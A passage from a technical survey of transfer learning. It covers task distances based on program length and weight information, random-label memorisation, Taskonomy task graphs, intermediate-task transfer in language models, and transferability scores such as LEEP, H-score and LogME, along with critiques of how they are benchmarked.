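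d(D₁ → D₂) = max over p₁ of min over p₂ of K(p₂ | p₁)

K(p₂ | p₁) is the length of the shortest program that produces p₂ given p₁, where p₁ and p₂ range over the simplest best rules for their tasks. The definition takes the minimum over p₂ because any good solution of the target will do. It takes the maximum over p₁ because training might have found any good solution of the source, including the least helpful one.

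The two directions differ because K(p₂ | p₁) is the length of both rules together minus the length of p₁. Suppose a rule for sorting photographs into a hundred kinds of object takes 1,000 bits, a rule for telling cats from dogs takes 300, and the two together take 1,100. Going from the hundred kinds to cats and dogs then takes 100 bits, and going back takes 800. The 700-bit difference equals the difference in length between the two rules.

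### Information in the weights

No algorithm can calculate K in general, so Achille, Paolini and colleagues replace it with a quantity for neural networks. Imagine storing a trained network as compactly as possible. A weight that could change freely without affecting the loss needs no bits, while a weight whose last digit matters needs many. To make this precise, they add noise to the trained weights, which gives a distribution Q, and fix a reference distribution P before training. The information in the weights is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ P), the number of extra bits it takes to describe weights drawn from Q to someone who knows only P. If both distributions are Gaussian and P is very wide, the information is approximately:

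½ log |F| + ½ k log λ²

Here F is the matrix of Fisher information, k is the number of weights and λ is now the width of P. The computable distance is the information in a network that solves both tasks, minus the information in a network that solves only the source. The maximum and minimum are taken as before. This distance depends on the network and the training algorithm, and it is no longer a true distance, since it lacks some of the properties the team proved for the original.

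The estimates mostly match intuition. The distance from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) to MNIST was shorter than the distance from MNIST to CIFAR-100. Subsets of CIFAR-100 were close to the full dataset, and pictures of clothes were close to the same pictures with inverted colours.

In *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018) compared estimated distances between tasks with actual fine-tuning times. They estimated the distances with an 18-layer network. They also fine-tuned networks from each dataset to the others and recorded how long each took to reach a set loss. Fine-tuning took longer for more distant pairs, and for some pairs it never reached the threshold. All the tasks were image classification on familiar benchmarks, so the results support a trend over a narrow range of targets but don't establish how well distance predicts fine-tuning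 time more generally.

Reversing the labels of the readmission sorter separates the four definitions sharply:

| Definition | What it requires | Same in both directions? | Distance when the labels swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David bound | Unlabelled inputs, plus labels to estimate λ | Input distance and λ, yes | Input distance 0, λ = 1 |
| Optimal transport | Labelled data and a distance between inputs | Yes | 0 |
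| Task2Vec | Labelled data and a probe network | Only the symmetric version | About 0 |
| Missing information | Shortest programs, or trained networks | No | A few bits |

Optimal transport gives 0 because it identifies each label by its inputs, and Task2Vec gives 0 because it does not depend on the order of the classes. Both measure how much more a model has to learn, and reversing a sorter requires learning almost nothing. For a pure redirection, the input distance is zero, but the task distance can range from zero to the maximum, depending on whether it includes the errors the model would make if used unchanged.

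None of the four applies directly to the depth estimation example, because they all assume that the answers are classes. Researchers who want to compare depth estimation with object naming can run the transfers and measure the results.

### Random labels

Suppose we give each of 10,000 photographs one of ten labels, chosen at random. Recording a label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so memorising all of them takes about 33,200 bits. The labels have no pattern that would let us shorten the list, and they don't help us label a new photograph. Reproducing them is a highly complex task under the previous section's definition. Achille, Paolini and colleagues wanted a definition that also reflects the lack of anything to learn from such labels.

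Two rules minimize L(p) + K(p). One contains the whole table of labels, which takes 33,200 bits and leaves nothing more to record. The other gives every label a probability of 1/10, which takes a few bits to state and leaves all 33,200 bits of labels to record. Because the totals are equal, the definition uses the simpler rule. The dataset therefore has a complexity of 33,200 bits but almost no structure, and the distance to it from any other task is a few bits.

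This verdict depends on β. If β is below 1, storing the table is penalized less than recording the labels separately, and the distance from an unrelated task becomes about 33,200 bits. The critical value is different in the version for neural networks. Achille, Paolini and colleagues trained a network on sets of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 randomly labeled images, and it began to fit all three at about the same β. Real datasets became learnable at higher values, where complexity is penalized more. The β at which a network starts to fit a dataset thus indicates how much structure the dataset has, largely independently of its size.

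Achille, Mbeng and Soatto tested whether memorisation takes time by replacing some of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. The more labels they replaced, the longer a network took to fit the data. This agreed with their theory after they had fitted its constants.

Memorising one random table can speed up memorising another, even though the two are independent and knowing the first doesn't shorten a description of the second. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that networks pretrained on random labels trained faster on new data than networks trained from scratch. They attributed this to the weights aligning with the main directions in which the images vary.

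Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured the size of the effect with a small network on CIFAR-10. After about five epochs (passes through the data), each further epoch of pretraining on one set of random labels saved about one epoch on another. This was roughly true even when the two sets used different photographs. For a while, pretraining on images made of random pixels was even more efficient than training on the target. The benefit disappeared when Yu and Guth drew new labels for the same images after every epoch.

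They then reset parts of the pretrained network to locate the benefit. The last layer's weights had grown about 24-fold, and larger weights give larger updates. Scaling them back to their original size removed their contribution. The earlier layers still contributed after the same rescaling, and part of their contribution came from the covariance of their weights. The experiment used one network and one set of images, and it measured only how fast the network fitted its training data. Still, it shows that pretraining can reduce the number of epochs needed for adaptation while the number of bits needed stays the same.

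Optimal transport handles part of this case well. When labels are random, the images under each label look like the whole collection, so the distance between two random labellings of the same photographs is almost zero. But optimal transport would put random pixels far from photographs, even though pretraining on random pixels also helped.

### A task contained in another

A model that can sort photographs into a hundred classes should need very little adjustment to sort only the ten that are animals. Achille, Paolini and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their distance from a combination of two datasets to either one is at most a constant, whatever the tasks. Optimal transport distance is the same in both directions, and it is positive in this example because the photographs from the other ninety classes have to be moved onto the animal ones.

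The proof requires tagging each input with the dataset it came from. Without the tags, a part can have more structure than the whole. For example, if 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs are given random labels, the whole set has no structure, but the 5,000 or so photographs whose labels happen to be right form a real task of telling cats from dogs. A model that has learned everything there is to learn from the whole set has learned nothing about that task. With tags, a solution of the combined task must include a solution of each part, and fine-tuning only needs to select one.

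### Close tasks that training cannot reach

These distances don't measure whether training can get a network from one task to another. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports a case in which it can't fully do so. The networks trained first on blurred photographs and then on sharp ones with the same labels. If the blur lasted too long in early training, accuracy on the sharp photographs was permanently lower. Blur introduced later had little or no effect.

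Turning the photographs upside down or permuting the labels left no such damage. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) split each image into left and right parts, blurred one of them for a period, and then trained for another 180 epochs without the blur. Longer periods of blur and deeper networks both increased the lasting damage.

Achille, Paolini and colleagues describe the blurred and sharp tasks as close in any intuitive sense, but say that a network trained on one cannot be fine-tuned to solve the other. The experiments support only the weaker claim that fine-tuning gives a worse solution. The tasks are also not close by some definitions, since a domain classifier could easily distinguish blurred images from sharp ones.

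To explain the damage, they introduce reachability. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each reducing the loss near the current position. A target is reachable if a chain of good solutions, each close to the last, leads from the starting weights to the best solution. On this account, training on blurred images leads the network to a solution that small steps cannot improve, although a better one exists elsewhere.

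### Whether distance bounds cost from below

Achille, Mbeng and Soatto put a number on this by calculating the probability that gradient descent moves from one set of weights to another in a given time. They found that it is approximately a product of two factors:

probability ≈ e^(−ΔC / 2D) × (how easily paths lead from start to end)

ΔC is the difference in complexity between the two solutions, including the loss, and D is the amount of randomness in training, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. The first factor depends only on the two endpoints, while the second, reachability, also depends on the network and the route. If reachability can only lower the probability of reaching the target, the first factor is an upper limit on that probability, and the expected time has a lower limit that rises with ΔC. This is why distance is claimed to set a minimum time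 for transfer. A distant target would always take long to reach, but a close one could too if its reachability is low.

The abstract of *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* calls these bounds strict, but the derivation is approximate. It treats the randomness of training as uniform in all directions, which the researchers acknowledge is false for real networks. It also assumes that a few well-separated paths dominate and, without proof, that the second factor never exceeds 1. The correction for the curvature of the loss has a plus sign in some equations and a minus sign in others, and only the plus sign makes the first factor a measure of task complexity. The floor is better read as a plausible hypothesis than as a theorem about networks in use.

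Even if the floor exists, it can be too low to be useful. Multiplying two numbers modulo a fixed number takes one line of code, so the task is close to every other when distance is measured by shortest programs. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained from scratch needed 1,200 epochs to learn it, while networks that had first learned modular addition needed 1,800 to 2,020.

The same experiments show a limit on any distance between tasks. Four networks learned addition under different training rules, then subtraction. Two of them took 1,408 and 1,572 epochs to learn subtraction, while the other two took 536 and 616. The two slower networks had spread the calculation more widely internally. All four had the same source and target tasks, so a distance that depends only on the tasks cannot explain a difference of two to three times. Finding out how many epochs a particular network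 needs may require running the transfer.

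## Task graphs: measuring relations by running every transfer

A task graph records how well a model trained on one task performs after it is adapted to another, for every pair of tasks in a collection. Each task is a point, and an arrow from one task to another is labeled with the measured result of that transfer. *Taskonomy* (2018) is the best-known example and covers 26 vision tasks. Zamir, Sax and colleagues built it to find out which tasks are most worth labeling data for when labeling data for all of them is too expensive.

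Taskonomy used 4 million indoor photographs from about 600 buildings, each labeled for every task. The input distance between any two tasks is therefore zero, and differences between transfers come from the tasks alone. Some tasks concern the flat image, such as finding edges. Others concern the scene's geometry, such as estimating depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces) or reshading (how the scene would look if lit from the camera). A few concern meaning, such as naming the type of room.

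### One network per task, one readout per pair

Zamir and colleagues first trained a separate network for each task on 120,000 images. Each network has an encoder, which turns an image into 2,048 numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into the answer. The encoders all have the same architecture.

The team then froze each encoder and trained a small two-layer readout from its output to each target task. The readouts had at most 16,000 training images, from buildings that were not in the encoders' training data. Both the readout and its training set had to be small, because a large network with plenty of data could learn the target from the raw photographs, and then every source would look equally good. The experiment therefore measures how easily a readout can extract the target from the source's features, not whether the information is there at all.

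Four of the 26 tasks, including colouring in black-and-white photographs, served only as sources. That left 22 targets with 25 sources each, or 550 transfers. A readout can also combine several encoders, but there are too many combinations to try them all, so the team mostly tested combinations of the five best single sources for each target. In total they trained about 3,000 transfer functions, which took 47,886 GPU hours, or about five and a half years on a single GPU.

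### From losses to affinities

The raw losses can't be combined directly in one matrix, because an error in depth and an error in naming a room have different units. Rescaling each target's losses to between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this, since output quality may improve quickly over one part of the range and slowly over another. Zamir and colleagues therefore used only the order of the losses. For each target, they compared every pair of sources and calculated the share of test images on which one did better than the other.

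Suppose the target is depth and there are three sources. Reshading beats surface normals on 60% of the images and beats edges on 80%, while normals beat edges on 75%. Dividing each share by its opposite gives the number of times better one source is than another, so 60% against 40% becomes 1.5. (The team first limits the shares to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which avoids dividing by zero.)

| Source | Against reshading | Against normals | Against edges | Affinity |
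|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshading | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.52 |
| Surface normals | 0.67 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Edges | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.12 |

The affinities are the principal eigenvector of this matrix of ratios, scaled to sum to 1. The calculation starts by giving each source a score of 1/3. Each round multiplies the ratios in each row by the scores of the sources they refer to, adds up each row, and rescales the three totals to sum to 1. The first round gives 0.51, 0.37 and 0.12. The second gives the values in the table, which further rounds leave unchanged to two decimals. A source scores highly by beating sources that also score highly. The method also reconciles small inconsistencies between the ratios. Here, two of the ratios imply that reshading is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times better than edges, the direct comparison gives 4, and the affinities give about 4.2.

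Affinities rank the sources for one target but don't show which target is harder to reach. If all three readouts were useless at finding vanishing points but beat one another as often as the depth readouts do, the tables for the two targets would be identical. The column adds up to 1 however good or bad the transfers are. A top affinity of 0.52 for one target and 0.40 for another means only that the best source stands out more for the first target.

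### Choosing which tasks to supervise

The last step is an integer program, an optimisation in which every variable is 0 or 1. There is one variable for each task, which is 1 if that task gets full supervision, and one for each transfer, which is 1 if the plan uses it. The program maximises the sum of the affinities of the chosen transfers, which users can weight by how much they care about each target. It has three constraints:

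- A plan can use a transfer only if it fully supervises all of that transfer's sources.
- Each target receives exactly one transfer, which may combine several sources.
- The total cost of labels for the supervised tasks stays within the budget.

Suppose we can supervise only one task, but need both depth and room layout. If reshading has an affinity of 0.52 for depth and 0.20 for layout, and surface normals have 0.36 and 0.50, the program selects normals because their affinities have the higher sum (0.86 versus 0.72). Finding the best plan for the whole collection takes a fraction of a second, so nearly all the compute goes into training the transfers.

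Zamir and colleagues report that such a plan cuts the labelled data needed for ten tasks by about two thirds while keeping nearly the same performance. Training ten networks separately on 120,000 images each takes 1.2 million labels. Fully supervising two tasks and giving the other eight 16,000 labels each would take 368,000 labels, a saving of 69%. With three tasks fully supervised, the total would be 472,000, a saving of 61%.

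### Gain and Quality

To evaluate the plans, the team defined two win rates, both measured on test images:

- Gain is the percentage of images on which the transferred network beats a network trained from scratch on the same data as the readout.
- Quality is the percentage of images on which it beats a network trained for the target on all 120,000 images.

A value of 50% means a tie. These measures are more comparable across targets than affinities are, because every target has the same two reference points. If the best transfer reaches a Quality of 45% for one target and 10% for another, 16,000 labels and transferred features almost replace full supervision for the first target but not for the second.

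Both measures fix the amount of data and record the performance, so neither is an adaptation cost, which would fix the performance and record the data needed to reach it. They also count how often one network beats another, but not by how much. Quality can also mislead because the fully supervised network may be poor. The team's network for estimating how a camera moved between two freely chosen views beat a simple average guess on only 60.2% of images, compared with 99.4% for surface normals. A transfer that tied with the camera network would have a Quality of 50% and still be a bad solution.

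### How stable the graph is

Zamir and colleagues' computed plans beat random plans with the same supervision budget by a wide margin on both Gain and Quality, so the choice of source clearly mattered. They also treated individual tasks as new, with only 16,000 labels. The transfers recommended by the graph beat both training from scratch and features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They usually lost to full supervision, but often with a win rate of around 40%.

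The ranking of sources also stayed similar on other photographs. The team ranked all the sources for scene classification and object classification on their own data, then tested the same encoders on Places, a collection of labelled scenes, and on ImageNet. The rank correlations were 0.857 and 0.823, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, they used only categories likely to occur in their own buildings, such as furniture and types of room. The results therefore support the ranking for similar indoor scenes, but not necessarily for other images such as X-rays. Changing the size of the networks fourfold, or the readouts' training data sixteenfold, barely changed the graph.

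Surface normals transferred better to depth than depth did to normals. One would expect the opposite, because normals can be calculated from depth by taking derivatives.

Transferring through an intermediate task brought almost no benefit. The team compared going directly from task A to task C with going from A to B and then to C, and the final losses were very close, whether B was a good match for A, for C or for both. The extra computation and labels for B made little difference, so the graph needs only direct arrows. If this result is general, intermediate targets can't make a distant target easier to reach, but the experiment covered only frozen encoders with small readouts.

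### Representation similarity

The largest drawback of *Taskonomy* is the compute needed to run all the transfers. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, replaced the transfers with a method that neuroscientists use to compare brain activity with computer models. They passed the same 500 images through two of the *Taskonomy* encoders. For each encoder, they measured how differently it represented every pair of images, as 1 minus the correlation between the two images' features, which gives 124,750 numbers. The similarity of two tasks is the rank correlation between their two sets of numbers. The score is high if, for example, both encoders represent a kitchen and a dining room similarly and a staircase differently from either.

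Dwivedi and Roig's method doesn't require training any transfers, and its scores agree fairly well with the measured transfers. The average rank correlation across 17 tasks was 0.76. The method's top-ranked source was the best one for 7 of the 17 targets and among the five best for 16. The method still needs a network trained on the target, but a small one trained on little data gave nearly the same rankings.

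This similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't represent the difference between transferring from normals to depth and from depth to normals. The two researchers answer that symmetry doesn't matter for ranking sources, since each target's ranking compares only sources. That is a fair defence if the aim is to pick a source, but a symmetric score can't show which direction is harder.

They also tested a target task from outside the *Taskonomy* data, which was to outline objects in the varied photographs of Pascal VOC. This time they fine-tuned the whole network from each starting point and scored it by the average overlap between predicted and true outlines.

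| Starting encoder | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Scene classification | 65.3% |
| Occlusion edges | 65.0% |
| Object classification | 64.9% |
| Object outlines (*Taskonomy* images) | 64.9% |
| Random weights | 60.8% |
| Autoencoder (reproducing the image) | 59.0% |
| Vanishing points | 58.9% |

Dwivedi and Roig were surprised that an encoder trained on the same task was not the best, but the top four differ by less than half a point, which could easily be noise. The bottom two rows are more informative because those encoders did worse than random weights, which is negative transfer, and their similarity scores were also low.

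### Learning tasks together

One might also expect a graph of transfers to show which tasks a single network can learn at once. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, using five of the *Taskonomy* tasks. They trained a network on each pair of tasks and compared it with two half-size networks, each trained on one of the tasks. The joint-training affinity of a pair is the average change in performance on the two tasks.

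With the smaller network, the best pair for joint training was surface normals and edges, at +3.95%. Depth and normals, which had the highest transfer affinity in *Taskonomy*, scored −0.54%. Across all ten pairs, the correlation between joint-training affinity and transfer affinity was −0.12. It was −0.14 with a larger network, −0.235 with 5% of the training data, and −0.153 with a different set of five tasks.

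Four values near zero make a strong positive relation unlikely. But with only ten pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a weak one could go unnoticed. Standley and colleagues point out that *Taskonomy*'s readouts detect similarities only in the encoders' final output, while joint training shares all the layers.

Joint-training affinity also depended on conditions such as network size. The values for the small network had a correlation of only 0.08 with those for the large one. Training with normals improved the other task in 15 of 16 networks, although performance on normals tended to fall. Two tasks can therefore transfer well when a network learns one after the other but interfere when it learns them together.

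### Language tasks

In language, transfer through an intermediate task has been more successful. In *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned all the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, on a source task and then on a target task. They did this for every pair of 33 tasks, 11 each of text classification, question answering and sequence labelling (giving each word a label, such as its part of speech). With three combinations of data sizes, they ran over 3,000 experiments.

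The relative transfer gain is the change in the target score divided by the score after fine-tuning BERT directly on the target. An improvement from 50 to 60 is a gain of 20%. The next table shows the average gain from the best source of each type, using all the source data and only 1,000 target examples.

| Type of source | Text classification targets | Question answering targets | Sequence labelling targets |
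|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 56.9% | 36.8% | 2.0% |
| Question answering | 44.3% | 63.3% | 5.3% |
| Sequence labelling | 45.6% | 39.2% | 20.9% |

Sources of the same type as the target worked best, but other types also helped a lot, except on sequence labelling targets. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, was a good source for a reading test that involves reasoning about numbers in a paragraph. The average gain from sources of the same type fell from 47.0% to 5.4% when all the target data was available. These averages include only the best source for each target, so they overstate the gain someone could expect when choosing a source in advance.

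Source dataset size mattered less than researchers had thought. When Vu and colleagues cut every source to 1,000 examples, a small sentence-similarity dataset was the best source for 6 of the 11 classification targets. They also adapted Task2Vec to language, and the adapted method often ranked the best source near the top.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, found much smaller gains. They froze the language model T5 and trained only 100 artificial tokens placed before each input, first on one of 13 sources and then on one of 10 targets. The average score was 77.2 without an intermediate task. A random source added 0.38 points, and the best method of choosing a single source added 0.91. Results varied a lot between sources and between training runs, mainly for targets with a few hundred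 to a few thousand examples. The gap between the two studies probably has several causes, including that Lin and colleagues trained far fewer parameters and didn't report the gain from whichever source turned out best.

Relative transfer gain depends on the target's baseline score, which makes it hard to compare across targets. Ten extra points are a gain of 50% on a target where the baseline scores 20, but 12.5% where it scores 80. The baseline here is BERT, which is already pretrained, so the gain measures only what the extra source adds to BERT.

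### Graphs for large models

Recent task graphs often omit training on the target, and measure what fine-tuning on one task does to a model's performance on the others. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, an open model that takes images and text, on each of 13 perception tasks. To compare targets of different difficulty, they defined the Perfection Gap Factor:

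PGF = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ceiling − accuracy before)

The ceiling is the highest accuracy possible on the target, set to 100% in most experiments. With a ceiling of 95%, a rise from 90% to 93% closes 60% of the gap, while a rise from 40% to 50% closes only 18%. This measure makes gains on different targets easier to compare than affinities do, but it is unstable near the ceiling. With a ceiling of 99%, a fall from 98% to 97% gives −1 by the formula (the paper's own example lists it as −0.5), and a fall from 98% to 90% would give −8.

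Low-level tasks, such as judging which of two points is closer, helped other tasks most when trained on and also gained most from training on others. The average benefit to other tasks grew as model size increased from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, while the average harm showed no consistent trend. The model saw no examples of the target tasks, so these results show how far a skill transfers but not how much data each target would need.

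*Donors and Recipients* (2025) uses a similar design for fine-tuning across tasks and languages. It averages the changes each language causes as a source and, separately, the changes each language receives as a target. Averaging a target's results over many sources is one way to find out whether it is hard to improve in general, which a ranking of sources can't show.

Transferring only a probe, a readout on a model's internal activations, takes less compute. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports training a probe on each of 25 tasks and testing it on all the others, in two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Probes transferred better between tasks that need the same type of reasoning. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 100,000 random regroupings of the tasks gave one as large. Some probes did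 worse than chance on another task, which would not show up in a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, applied *Taskonomy*'s integer program to a language model that plays word and grid games. The 15 tasks were each a role in one of nine games, with 585 training transcripts per task. They used the game scores directly instead of converting them to affinities. Training on a game was not always the best way to improve at it. As the clue-giver in the word game Codenames, the model scored 0.27 after training on that role, but 0.44 after training to pick out a grid from a description. With only 20 test transcripts per task, a difference of this size may come from a handful of games.

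Some transfers helped in one direction and did harm in the other. Momentè and colleagues also checked whether changes in the model's weights could predict these effects. For each task, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and compared the differences. Similar changes indicated that two tasks shared a game or a role, but barely predicted which transfers worked.

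## Transferability scores: predicting a transfer without training

A transferability score estimates, with little computation, how well a pretrained model will do on a target task. Researchers run a sample of labelled target examples through the model once, then apply a formula to the model's outputs and the labels. A higher score should mean better performance after adaptation. Running every transfer, as Zamir and colleagues did, would take a single GPU years. By contrast, Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, timed a popular score at about a third of a second for 1,000 examples with 1,000 features each, not counting the pass through the model.

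Transferability scores can help choose which of several models to adapt to a given target, and most tests of scores concern this use. They can also help estimate which of several targets would be easier for a given model, which is closer to the question of the resources adaptation requires.

### Negative conditional entropy

Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, estimated transferability from labels alone. Their method needs one set of inputs that has labels for both tasks, such as discharge notes marked for readmission and for refused insurance claims. With Z for the source labels and Y for the target labels, the conditional entropy is:

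H(Y | Z) = − Σ P(y, z) · log [P(y, z) / P(z)]

P(y, z) is the share of inputs with target label y and source label z, and the sum runs over all pairs of labels. The result is the average uncertainty about the target label that remains once we know the source label. The score is the negative of this number, so 0 is the best possible value.

Tran and colleagues proved that the score limits how badly a transfer can go:

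target log-likelihood ≥ source log-likelihood − H(Y | Z)

Log-likelihood here is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label on the training data. The proof constructs a target classifier that runs the source classifier and then converts each source label into target labels in the proportions found in the data. A readout trained on the frozen features will do at least as well as this classifier, as long as the classifier is among those the training can choose from.

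If the target is the source with its labels reversed, each source label determines the target label, so H(Y | Z) is 0. Negative conditional entropy therefore gives a pure redirection of the readmission sorter its highest possible score, 0.

Tran and colleagues also estimated how hard a task is in itself, as the conditional entropy of its labels given a trivial task in which every input has the same label. This equals the entropy of the task's labels, so every evenly balanced two-class task has a hardness of log 2, or about 0.69, whether the labels separate cats from dogs or come from coin flips. The team acknowledges that the estimate ignores the inputs, but it correlated strongly with measured difficulty on their image datasets.

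### LEEP

*LEEP* (log expected empirical prediction; Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for shared inputs by using the pretrained classifier's predictions on the target examples in place of source labels. For example, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet gives every picture a probability for each ImageNet class, even if none of the classes fits.

Suppose there are four target images and a source model with two classes.

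| Image | Target label | Probability of source class 1 | Probability of source class 2 | Predicted probability of the correct target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | a | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | b | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 4 | b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.78 |

Running the images through the model gives the two middle columns. The next step is to calculate the probability of each target label given each source class. The probabilities for class 1 add up to 2.0, and images labelled a contribute 1.7 of that, so P(a | 1) = 0.85 and P(b | 1) = 0.15. For class 2, P(a | 2) = 0.15 and P(b | 2) = 0.85.

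The third step uses these proportions to predict the target labels. For image 1, the probability of label a is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. LEEP is the average logarithm of the last column:

LEEP = (1/n) · Σᵢ log [Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) · θ(xᵢ)_z]

Here θ(xᵢ)_z is the probability the model gives to source class z for image i. In the example, LEEP is about −0.30. If the model had given both classes a probability of 0.5 for every image, each prediction would be 0.5 and LEEP would be −0.69.

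We can also calculate negative conditional entropy by assigning each image its most probable source class. Class 1 then always goes with a and class 2 with b, so the score is 0, the highest possible. LEEP is lower because it accounts for the model's uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues state that LEEP can't fall below negative conditional entropy plus the average log probability of those most probable classes, but here that floor would be −0.16 and LEEP is below it. The inequality holds only if both scores use the same estimate of P(y | z), whereas here negative conditional entropy counts whole labels and LEEP counts probabilities.

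LEEP also can't exceed the log-likelihood of the best readout on the frozen features, if the readouts considered include LEEP's own predictor. The gap can be large, since a trained readout could separate these four images perfectly and bring its log-likelihood close to 0.

### The H-score

Both of these scores need source classes, which a model pretrained without labels doesn't have. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, work with the model's features instead. They first presented their measure, the H-score, in 2019:

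H(f) = tr[cov(f)⁻¹ · cov(E[f | Y])]

For each target example, f is the list of features and E[f | Y] is the average of f over the example's class. The covariance matrix, cov, records how much each feature varies and how much each pair of features varies together, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix.

With a single feature, the H-score is the share of the feature's variance that lies between classes. If the feature is the probability of source class 1 in the example above, the class averages are 0.85 and 0.15, with a variance of 0.1225. The variance of all four values is 0.125, so the H-score is 0.98, out of a maximum of 1 for two classes. With many features, the inverse covariance prevents duplicate features from counting twice.

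Bao and colleagues derive the formula from the log loss used to train classifiers. If inputs and labels depend only weakly on each other, minimising this loss is approximately a least-squares problem, and the lowest loss a linear readout can reach is a constant minus a multiple of H(f). *PACTran* (2022) argues that the H-score is therefore optimal only for a least-squares objective, which people rarely use to train classifiers.

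To compare different targets, Bao and colleagues divide the H-score by the score of the best possible features for the target, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Someone choosing between sources for one target doesn't need to do this, because the divisor is the same for every source. On eight of the *Taskonomy* tasks, the H-score and the measured affinities gave the same two best sources for each of the two classification targets. They also gave the same four best sources for the three-dimensional tasks, but the order of those four differed more.

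The H-score is unreliable when there are few target examples. A network can have 2,048 features while the target has 250 images, which is too few to estimate how every pair of features varies together. On artificial data, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the estimated score could be about 75 times the true one. They fixed this by shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a simple matrix that treats the features as unrelated and equally variable. On 50 small five-class tasks with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, shrinkage raised the H-score's correlation with accuracy from 0.03 to 0.87.

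### LogME

You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, approached the same problem of scarce data by averaging over readouts. One could simply train the best linear readout and record how well it fits. But with 2,048 features and 250 images, some linear readout will usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. LogME is the logarithm of the maximum evidence, where evidence is the probability of the labels averaged over all possible readouts:

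LogME = max over α, β of (1/n) · log ∫ p(w | α) · p(y | F, w, β) dw

F is the table of features for n target examples, y is the list of labels and w is the list of readout weights. α sets how close to zero the weights should be, and β sets how closely the labels should follow the readout's output. For classification, the calculation is run once per class, with labels coded as 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and the results are averaged. A readout that fits by accident adds little to the integral, because most readouts near it fit badly. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) also says that averaging over readouts prevents overfitting.

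LogME works for models pretrained without labels and for target tasks that involve predicting a number, such as depth. Swapping the two labels of a binary task doesn't change LogME, LEEP or the H-score, so a classifier with its labels reversed gets the same score as the original.

### Later scores

Later researchers have summarised the features and labels in other ways:

- N-LEEP replaces the source classes in LEEP with clusters that a Gaussian mixture model finds in the features.
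- TransRate estimates the mutual information between features and labels, which is how much one reveals about the other.
- OTCE, by Tan, Li and Huang (2021), in *OTCE*, combines an optimal transport distance between the two sets of inputs with conditional entropy.
- PACTran uses PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of a classifier on new data.
- SFDA projects the features so that classes separate better, then adds noise to imitate the difficulty of fine-tuning.
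- NCTI measures how far the features are from the tightly clustered state they would reach at the end of fine-tuning.
- ETran adds an estimate of whether the target inputs resemble the data on which the model was pretrained.

OTCE needs the source data, as well as some completed transfers to fit the weights on the parts of its score. The other scores need only the pretrained model and the target sample.

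### Weighted Kendall's tau

To test a score, researchers fine-tune every candidate model on a target, then check whether the score ranked the models in the order of their accuracy. Kendall's tau measures this agreement as the number of pairs of models in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking has a tau of 1, a reversed ranking −1, and a random ranking 0 on average.

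Someone choosing a model cares most about the top of the list, so weighted tau gives more weight to pairs that include one of the best models. If r and s are two models' positions by true accuracy, counting from 0 for the best, the pair's weight is 1/(r + 1) + 1/(s + 1), and the divisor is the total weight of all pairs. With four models, swapping the best two gives a weighted tau of 0.52 and swapping the worst two gives 0.81, while the unweighted tau is 0.67 both times.

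### A fixed ranking beats the scores

Agostinelli and colleagues (2022) ran more than 700,000 experiments and concluded that how well a score works depends heavily on the experimental setup. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) went further in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* and argued that the standard benchmark can't show whether scores work. SITE (source-independent transferability estimation) covers all scores that don't need the source data.

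The benchmark has 11 image networks pretrained on ImageNet, including four ResNets and three DenseNets, families in which the models differ mainly in depth. The largest ResNet, ResNet-152, was the best model on 8 of 10 target datasets. The team therefore ranked the 11 models once, based on size and on alternating the two families, and used that ranking for every target. They compared it with six scores on six datasets.

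| Method | Average weighted tau |
|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 0.91 |
| LogME | 0.57 |
| N-LEEP | 0.55 |
| H-score | 0.55 |
| SFDA | 0.45 |
| TransRate | 0.20 |
| GBC (a measure of how far classes overlap) | 0.01 |

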